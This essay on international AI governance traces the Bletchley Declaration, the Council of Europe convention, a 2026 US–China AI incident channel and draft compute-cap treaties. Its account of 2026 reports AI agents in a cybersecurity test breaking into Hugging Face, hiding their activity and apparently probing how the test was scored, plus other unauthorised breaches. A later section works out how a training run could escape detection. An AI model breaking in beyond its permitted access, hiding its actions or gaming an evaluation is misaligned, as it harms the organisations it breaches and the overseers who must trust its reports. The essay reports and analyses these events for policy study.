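Politicians were slower to take up AI, at least in Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion articles on AI in leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. The paper describes the Swedish parliament as relatively silent on AI, but it counted newspaper articles, not parliamentary debates. In Kingdon's terms, ChatGPT had put a problem on the agenda before politicians had settled on a policy.

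### From the open letter to Bletchley Park

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Many AI researchers and some company heads signed it, but no government imposed the pause. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied that the real risks were immediate ones, such as job losses, disinformation and unfair decisions by automated systems.

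In May the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Hiroshima and set up a process to agree on principles for advanced AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of human extinction from AI alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, were among those who signed.

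Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a summit on AI safety for that autumn. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning from the previous week. The warning probably helped Sunak present the idea, but he had already met the heads of the same three companies in May and discussed AI with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima.

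Governments then finished three texts in four days, and a binding convention followed in 2024.

| Text | Date agreed | Days since ChatGPT's release | Who agreed to it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | 334 | G7 leaders | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 336 | 28 countries and the EU | None |
| Statement on safety testing | 2 November 2023 | 337 | Ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies | None |
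| Council of Europe convention | 17 May 2024 | 534 | The Council's Committee of Ministers | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |

The Bletchley Declaration took longer to follow ChatGPT's release than the Partial Test Ban Treaty took to follow the Cuban Missile Crisis. The treaty was signed 281 days after the crisis ended and, unlike the declaration, limited weapons. This comparison is a little unfair because ChatGPT's release was not an emergency. The declaration came 147 days after the summit was announced, about as long as the two nuclear accident conventions took after Chernobyl.

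### What the texts commit anyone to

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven voluntary actions for developers. Under the code, developers should test their systems before and after release, including for whether they can help someone make biological weapons, hack computers or copy themselves. Developers should also publish each system's capabilities and limits, share information about incidents, and protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it.

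The governments promised much less. They committed to developing proposals for monitoring whether developers follow the code, and they let each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way. The code was meant as a stopgap while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. It sets no threshold for which systems count as advanced.

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) goes further, warning that the most capable models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks, develop their own safety policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They recognised that their policies might differ, and none of their commitments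 required them to restrict any AI system.

Besides the G7 members, the 28 countries included India, Brazil, Kenya, Saudi Arabia and, most importantly, China. Britain had invited China despite objections from some Conservative politicians, including Sunak's predecessor, Liz Truss. Sunak argued that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China had its own reasons to attend. Two weeks before the summit, it had published a Global AI Governance Initiative calling for all countries to have an equal say in the rules. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China at Bletchley Park.

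The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day on cooperation between governments and companies in testing new models, lists the United States, Britain, eight other countries, the EU and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not China. The summit's declaration could include both the United States and China because it required so little of them. Testing would have meant discussing the weaknesses of a country's best models, and Britain worked on that only with friendly governments. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for weapons inspectors also applies to AI testers.

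### Earlier groundwork

The texts of 2023 also came quickly because much of their language already existed. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had adopted principles in May 2019 calling for AI to be safe, transparent and accountable. A month later the G20, which includes China, endorsed principles drawn from them. The Hiroshima code says it builds on the OECD's principles. According to Inflection AI's statement *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, the code also drew on voluntary promises that Inflection and other American companies had made at the White House in July 2023.

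*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a study for the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, reports that all 38 OECD members, ten other countries and the EU had adopted the OECD's principles by 2025. UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 that applies to all 194 of its members. The general parts of the Bletchley Declaration took four and a half years, counting from the OECD's principles, while the passages on catastrophic risk from the most capable models were newer.

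The OECD had prepared values that nearly every government could accept. But in 2023 governments had no draft limit on AI comparable to the test-ban draft of August 1962, which already defined what states must not do.

### The binding convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, began work on an AI treaty well before ChatGPT was released. It set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether a binding agreement was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate one.

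Hoxtell, who interviewed people involved, reports that the European Commission deliberately slowed the talks on the convention until EU governments gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began the following spring. ChatGPT came out in the same month as the mandate, so it is hard to say how much the chatbot contributed to the faster pace. European leaders promised in May 2023 to finish the convention as a priority, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence*. The Committee of Ministers adopted it a year later, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, five years after the preparatory work began.

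The convention requires its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its scope, as the Council of Europe (2024) published it, has several gaps:

- A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security.
- National defence is outside its scope altogether.
- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy.
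- Each party must address the risks from private companies, but may choose between the convention's own rules and "other appropriate measures".

Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the national security clause as a "blanket exemption". The exemption for research may be more important for the dangers that the open letter described, because it covers most of the work of training a new model. The convention requires parties to assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but leaves the decision to them.

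Hoxtell attributes much of this flexibility to a choice to favor wide participation over strict terms. The United States had no comprehensive AI law and wanted the treaty to cover only governments' use of AI. The EU was already preparing a stricter law, the AI Act, so European negotiators could accept a looser treaty in return for more signatories, though China took no part.

The convention is still not in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, which the EU deposited on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention needs four more ratifications, including all three from members. If these had been deposited in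 October 2026, the convention could have taken effect in February 2027 at the earliest. The Chernobyl notification convention took effect a month after its adoption.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, reports that the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". He means that governments gain a reputation for supporting binding rules as soon as they sign, while the duties and the body that would monitor them must wait for ratification. Signing does oblige a government not to defeat the treaty's purpose. But most of the benefit to its reputation comes with signing, so it has little reason to hurry to ratify.

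### What lasted

The most durable results of Bletchley are a report and the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. Britain and the United States each announced one at the time of the summit. Japan, Canada, South Korea and others followed, and in May 2024 several governments agreed to link their institutes in a network. The two original institutes have survived changes of government, but both were renamed in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

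The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a panel led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to review the scientific evidence on AI risk. The review became the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition came out in January 2025 and second in February 2026. The report doesn't recommend policies, which makes it easier for rival governments to support.

The summits moved away from safety. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to define intolerable levels of risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. This was the closest any of the summits came to a limit, but each company would set its own thresholds and judge its own compliance.

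France hosted the third summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, which had launched the summits, said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which ended in another voluntary declaration that both the United States and China endorsed.

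### Groundwork or substitute

Supporters can point out that voluntary texts have become binding before, as the nuclear accident guidelines did after Chernobyl. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, see the G7's framework as a promising sign of international alignment. The framework's provisions on testing and sharing incident information could serve as a basis for a treaty. The safety institutes could supply experts, whereas the test-ban negotiators of 1958 had to assemble theirs from scratch.

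The comparison is only partly convincing, because the nuclear guidelines were much more specific about what to report. The Hiroshima code asks companies to share information "as appropriate", and the Bletchley Declaration does not define an AI incident. Negotiators could reuse some of the language after a crisis, but they would still have to write most of the definitions.

Critics can argue that the declarations replaced limits. In March 2023 the public debate was about stopping the largest training runs. By November governments had produced texts that let training continue, and they could tell voters they had acted. Jimoh's point about reputation applies even more strongly to a declaration, which a government does not have to ratify.

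This argument probably overstates the declarations' influence in 2023. No major government had proposed an international limit on training, and nobody had worked out how to verify one. The United States and China would probably not have accepted a limit that year even without a summit. The declarations also did not prevent binding rules where a draft already existed. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and after ChatGPT appeared, legislators added stricter duties for the kind of model behind it. The European Parliament passed the law in March 2024.

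The criticism is more persuasive for the years after Bletchley, when governments had regular summits, testing institutes and a scientific panel. They could have used these to draft limits for a future crisis, but at the Paris and New Delhi summits they mostly discussed other things.

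## The AI incidents of 2026 and the US–China incident channel

ChatGPT's release harmed nobody, so the declarations of 2023 are weak evidence of how rival governments would respond to an AI emergency. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 25 September, 71 days after the disclosure, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up an incident channel, a link for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

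### The incidents and the companies' response

The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were taking part in a cybersecurity test. Nearly 700 of them broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity, according to Reuters, as cited by the American government's broadcaster VOA. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

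According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites.

The July attack met Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, and the public learned of it three days after it ended. But it was far less frightening than the missile crisis, because people were mostly alarmed about what such agents might do in the future.

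Some of the pressure for a response came from inside the industry. Employees published a letter on 28 July, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These commitments were much like a unilateral-reciprocal measure between states.

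The companies also paused some of their work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had stopped one stage of training its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after another incident, and Reuters reported that it had shelved a release planned for October. These were the only actual limits on AI development after that summer's incidents, and each company could lift its own whenever it chose.

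### Plans from before the attack

When they met in Beijing in May 2026, two months before the attack, Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start an official dialogue on AI. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments had not held such talks since May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House and the State Department led the American side of the earlier talks and treated them as a matter of national security and technology policy, while China seemed to value them more as a way to steady the whole relationship.

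The earlier contacts produced one understanding about weapons. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

The leaders' September meeting was not a response to the attack either. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published a week after the Beijing summit, already expected the two men to meet again in September. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says that Reuters reported plans on 21 July for AI talks before Xi's visit. Quartz (2026) adds that Reuters had five sources and that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, would lead the American delegation. The Reuters report came only five days after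 Hugging Face's disclosure, so officials had probably begun planning the talks before the attack.

According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators attributed the American interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. The partnerships cannot explain why the talks began, because the two governments had agreed to the dialogue two months before the conference, but fear of Chinese progress may still have contributed.

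### New York and Washington

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). The two sides agreed to keep talking, despite deep mistrust and accusations of AI theft. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) counts the meeting as their first AI dialogue, which would explain why both governments later referred to the "next" exchange.

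Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the last afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The White House announced the incident channel late that night in a fact sheet on the whole visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both documents.

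| | American text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

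The texts match closely, unlike the American and Soviet accounts of Arthur Dean's talks in 1962. The two governments openly disagreed only about vocabulary. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. For now both governments plainly mean AI in general, but the difference could matter later. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a government could use that narrower meaning to claim that an ordinary failure did not count.

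China's separate account of the leaders' meeting went a little further than either text. Lonergan quotes it as calling on both countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and to keep AI under human control.

### What the governments left undefined

The announcement left out most of what an official would need to know in order to use the channel:

- **Triggers.** The American text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out.
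- **Information to share.** It is unclear what each side would tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- **Contact points.** Public statements did not identify who would staff the channel, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November.
- **Response.** The same statements did not explain what would happen after an alert.

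The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents also lacked a clear threshold, but it at least listed the facilities it covered and what a report had to contain.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

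In 2026, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, but not about the Australian portal, which was in a third country. Chan's would probably not have required it to report either incident. A low threshold would produce many notices about matters that one government regards as its own business, while a high one would miss early failures that might warn of something worse.

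Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons. The channel suits accidents better than attacks. After an accident, both governments may want the facts to come out quickly, but a government that has ordered an attack has strong reasons to deny it or call it an accident. In 1961, the CIA raised the same problem about a telephone line to the Kremlin.

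A government also has to learn of an incident before it can report one. Triolo argues that both countries would first need rules requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents to their own authorities. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing reports to each other, and they would probably need technical staff. The United States took a weaker step on 29 September, when Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it cannot require companies to report incidents.

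Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks began, anticipated much of this. It argued that both countries needed agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through. Without them, the leaders' approval would produce "a channel rather than a process".

### Why the channel contains no limits

Lonergan treats the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures and argues that they are not arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development or alter the balance between them, and they include no verification or enforcement. As a confidence-building measure, the channel could be worth having even if neither country ever slows its AI development.

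Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the results of the September summit may be close to the most the US–China relationship will allow. He says the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In a joint slowdown, the Americans would therefore lose some of the benefit of their lead, while China would risk having to accept second place. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the American freeze proposal of 1964.

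Trump openly opposed a slowdown. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that he later said the United States was not going to put on the brakes. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepted dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control".

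Xi sounded more cautious and spoke of a responsibility to develop AI for good and keep it under human control, but this was still a commitment to develop it. Lonergan notes that China's current five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Chinese commentators expected Washington to tighten its technology controls whatever the talks produced, so Beijing could easily have seen an American proposal for limits as another attempt to hold China back.

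The need for secrecy could limit even a modest channel. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in periods of tension but will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information. A frank report on how a model failed might also reveal what the model can do. Coe and Vaynman describe the same trade-off for inspections, although a notice reveals much less than an inspection because the government sending it decides what to include.

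### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more ambitious than anything in the September texts. China had not been among the countries that agreed at Bletchley Park to cooperate on testing.

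After the talks, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA reported that the understanding did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gave a more general version, in which Xi told Trump that they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts.

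Bessent's phrases describe different rules. Requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" would cover even the choice of a single target. Requiring it before the launch of a "major military operation" would still allow AI to choose targets once the operation had begun. The 2024 understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but it was clearer about which decision it covered, and the White House had published it.

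Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, agrees with the principle but thinks it needs clear rules about which decisions must stay with people. He told VOA that without such rules, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on a machine's recommendations. A person would then be involved, as the understanding requires, but would not really be making the decision.

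Trump added his own promise on 20 November, telling reporters that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI but giving no details of their content or timing (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). In Shenzhen he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he was objecting only to rules made by many countries, but he did not explain what he would accept from China alone. Domestic pressure may have influenced him. Outages in American computer systems had been growing, and he had replaced the White House cyber director.

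The rivalry over technology continued. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

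It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place as a separate session. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, and The Korea Times had interpreted "next exchange" as that meeting in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But a conversation between two presidents could not have settled who staffs the channel or how officials compare testing methods.

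The two armed forces did hold working meetings that month. A group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. A second group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how both sides were applying existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). In the AI dialogue, the two sides still had to write their rules.

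Even the two countries' militaries were slow to reach new agreements. After the September summit, Beijing disclosed that the militaries were preparing a memorandum on preventing accidents. In early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) described the memorandum as still unfinished. Disagreements among American officials had contributed to the delay.

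### Whether the incidents produced the channel

Trump and Xi would almost certainly have met in September without the attack on Hugging Face, and their officials would probably have discussed AI. The attack is more likely to have affected the incident channel itself. The leaders agreed on a dialogue in May, and the American proposal for a notification system seems to have become public only on 20 September. Between those dates, AI agents broke into a real company, other disclosures followed, and concern about AI grew in Washington. By 14 September, fears of catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

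Even this evidence is circumstantial. In late July, before most of the disclosures, Asia Times already expected AI risks to top the agenda. Bessent, quoted by Lonergan, justified the proposal by the need for "more transparency" between the two leading AI powers, a reason that applied equally in May. A warning link is also an obvious first step for rivals because it requires little of either side and limits nothing. The incidents probably made the channel more urgent and gave officials concrete examples to discuss, but the two governments might well have agreed on something similar without them.

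The announcement came on 25 September 2026, 71 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The hotline and the Chernobyl conventions took longer to follow the crises that prompted them. The announcement came five days after the first proposal, counting from New York, or about four months after it, counting from the dialogue agreed in May. But the two governments had agreed only to set the channel up. The hotline took another 76 days to negotiate after the Soviet Union had accepted the idea. Negotiations of the same length after the US–China announcement would end on 10 December.

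## Whether an AI crisis could produce binding limits quickly

If an AI incident worse than those of 2026 persuaded the United States and China to accept limits, their negotiators could start from several drafts by researchers and campaigners, none of which binds any government. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, an older draft co-written by Andrea Miotti, would ban AI systems that take more than a set amount of computation to develop. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book on superintelligence *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is much broader. Its writers admit that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

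### What the drafts settle

The most detailed draft agreement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles. It comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin with the United States and China because they lead the world in AI by a wide margin, and other countries would join later.

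The draft measures training by the number of operations (individual calculations) it takes, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It measures groups of chips against the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Subject | What the text settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, inspectors' approval above 10²² | Whether these numbers, which are guesses, are right |
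| Existing chips | Any cluster above 16 H100s must be in a declared site within 120 days | A precise definition of an AI chip |
| New chips | Tracking from the factory to a declared site | Which factories and equipment to monitor, and how |
| Use of chips | Continuous checks at declared sites | Which checks to use |
| Research | No work that makes general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train | The line between monitored and forbidden work |
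| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and removal or disabling of the leaver's chips | Little |
| End of the limits | No expiry date | What would count as safe enough |

Negotiators could take up some clauses almost at once. Each government would give a joint technical body a register of its chip clusters and update it at least every 90 days. A government would acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The withdrawal clause refers to "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's "subject matter", wording Harriman and Gromyko settled on in 1963.

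The AI draft's inspection clauses are not fully worked out. Each country could face up to 20 challenge inspections a year, with access within 24 hours. But the United States and China would both have to consent to every inspection, so either could veto a search of its own territory. Khrushchev suggested a fixed quota in 1959 to avoid such votes, but the AI draft includes both a quota and a veto. Its timetable is also inconsistent. Governments would have 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16 H100s, but an appendix allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100.

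Other clauses are fully drafted but far from politically feasible. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval for each training run above 10²² operations, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's project. Another article authorises sabotage and, as a last resort, military action against efforts to build superintelligence, even in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for their agreement.

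The most serious gap is that the text doesn't settle how to check what the chips are doing. It lists inspectors, cameras, power measurements and devices built into the chips, but leaves the choice to a technical body that nobody has created, whereas the partial test-ban draft of 1962 needed no such body.

It is also unclear when the limits would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that researchers have given this question little attention, and that none of the earlier arms control and environmental agreements surveyed specifies when it would end entirely. Finke recommends a fixed period, with a new organisation to set the conditions for relaxing the limits afterwards. That would suit a crisis, because governments could adopt the limits before agreeing on those conditions. However, Finke recognises that companies expecting the limits to lapse could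 use the time to prepare for faster development.

### What outsiders can see

Large AI data centres are hard to hide because they need big buildings, electrical substations and transmission lines, and give off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably track sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. These are judgements, whereas in 1963 Gilpatric could give senators estimated odds of identifying a nuclear test of a given size.

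Heavy power use can help an agency find possible data centres but can't confirm what a site is, because aluminium smelters need similar transmission lines. The draft's supporters therefore suggest inspecting smelters to make sure that nobody has secretly converted them into data centres.

Governments can also track the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them. With so few suppliers, governments could track most new chips from the factory, although China is developing its own supply chain. Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China.

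None of these methods shows what work is being done inside a building. A data centre training a new model can look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. With 2025 methods, training required much more data traffic between chips than running a finished model. Slow cables between the chips could therefore hinder training while still allowing finished models to run, but inspectors would have to go inside to check the cables. Aaron Scher acknowledges in his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

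Devices built into the chips might eventually do some of this checking remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker ones could be ready in months. Until then, in Coe and Vaynman's terms, the two countries could make a closed deal on the number of very large sites they build, but a deal on training would have to be open.

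Switching chips off would be a cruder limit but easier to check. The draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors cannot adequately monitor, and inspectors can confirm that a chip is off without learning what it was doing. But these chips also run existing models, so switching them off would interrupt services that people and businesses use every day.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

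An example shows how much a limit on visible sites would miss. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in that time, so the company needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they draw about 45 megawatts.

The example assumes a reasonable but somewhat slow speed, about 40 percent of the H100's maximum of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in a common 16-bit number format. The training times that Scher and colleagues calculate use a faster, less precise format and imply about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At that speed, the company would need only about 13,000 chips and 18 megawatts.

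The power figure is less certain. An H100 uses 700 watts, doubled here to allow for the rest of the computer, the network and the cooling. The chips alone would draw about 22 megawatts, or 9 at the faster speed. Newer chips that do more work per watt would reduce the total further. Breakdowns would raise it, since the company would need spare chips or more time.

By these estimates, intelligence agencies could probably find the site. The following table, which uses the original assumptions, shows how the company could avoid being found by changing the run.

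| Run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| The same run over a year | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| The same run divided among 33 sites | About 1,000 per site | 1.4 megawatts per site |
| A model of equal ability after three years of better algorithms | 1,200 | 1.7 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, the draft's limit | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

A company that trained for a year instead of 90 days could use a site with fewer than 10,000 chips, though its model would be older by the time it finished. Splitting the work among many sites is harder because the chips must exchange so much data. The draft tries to prevent this by counting chips that share a workload as one cluster and by restricting research into dispersed training. Those rules would help only if inspectors could discover that the sites were connected.

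The fourth row assumes that the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by about two thirds a year, the historical rate that Scher and colleagues use. Because of this decline, they want to restrict research as well as chips. The last row shows that even a run at their limit would need too few chips for satellites to find. A limit near 10²⁶ would be much easier to check from outside, but it would permit runs a hundred times larger than they consider safe.

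Sites that everyone can see pose the opposite problem. At the same rates, a one-gigawatt data centre would have about 710,000 chips and could finish the run in four days, or in 90 days using less than 5 percent of its chips while the rest served customers. Satellite images probably wouldn't show whether the site was doing the run.

### Steps without an agreed text

Governments and companies could also act first and invite others to follow, as Bush did in 1991. A government could require companies to report serious incidents, or improve security at its AI laboratories, without losing much if its rival did neither. But these steps would not limit AI development.

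A country would give up more by pausing training. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a three-month American pause that China ignored would use up almost half the lead. China would also have little reason to match the pause, since continuing would let Chinese companies catch up.

A developer that fears its own system has a reason to pause even if its competitors continue, because the pause protects the developer itself. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without waiting for competitors, after its agents had broken into another company. Such a pause is likely to be short, because the reason for it disappears once the company believes it has fixed the fault.

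Bidgood and Revill advise states to define the scope of a unilateral step clearly and to show publicly that they have carried it out, even if the rival does not respond. An AI company could do this by stating which training runs it had stopped and letting outside evaluators confirm that they had stopped. A government could then make the pause binding on the company's domestic competitors, but it would still need an agreement, or a matching law abroad, to restrain foreign ones.

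### Differences from 1963

In 1963 the three governments owned the bombs whose testing they agreed to limit. Private companies own many of the chips and models that an AI agreement would cover, so governments would need to pass domestic laws as well as sign the agreement, which can take years. Congress passed the law that applied the chemical weapons ban to American companies in 1998, five years after the convention opened for signature.

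China could impose rules on companies faster, but enforcing them might be just as hard. *Local detours on a narrow path* describes how Chinese regulators could follow a treaty at first, then give way to AI laboratories and local officials. They might tolerate an underreported training run, then a test in which a laboratory hid what its model could do. Such concessions could add up to a serious violation even if leaders in Beijing had meant to comply.

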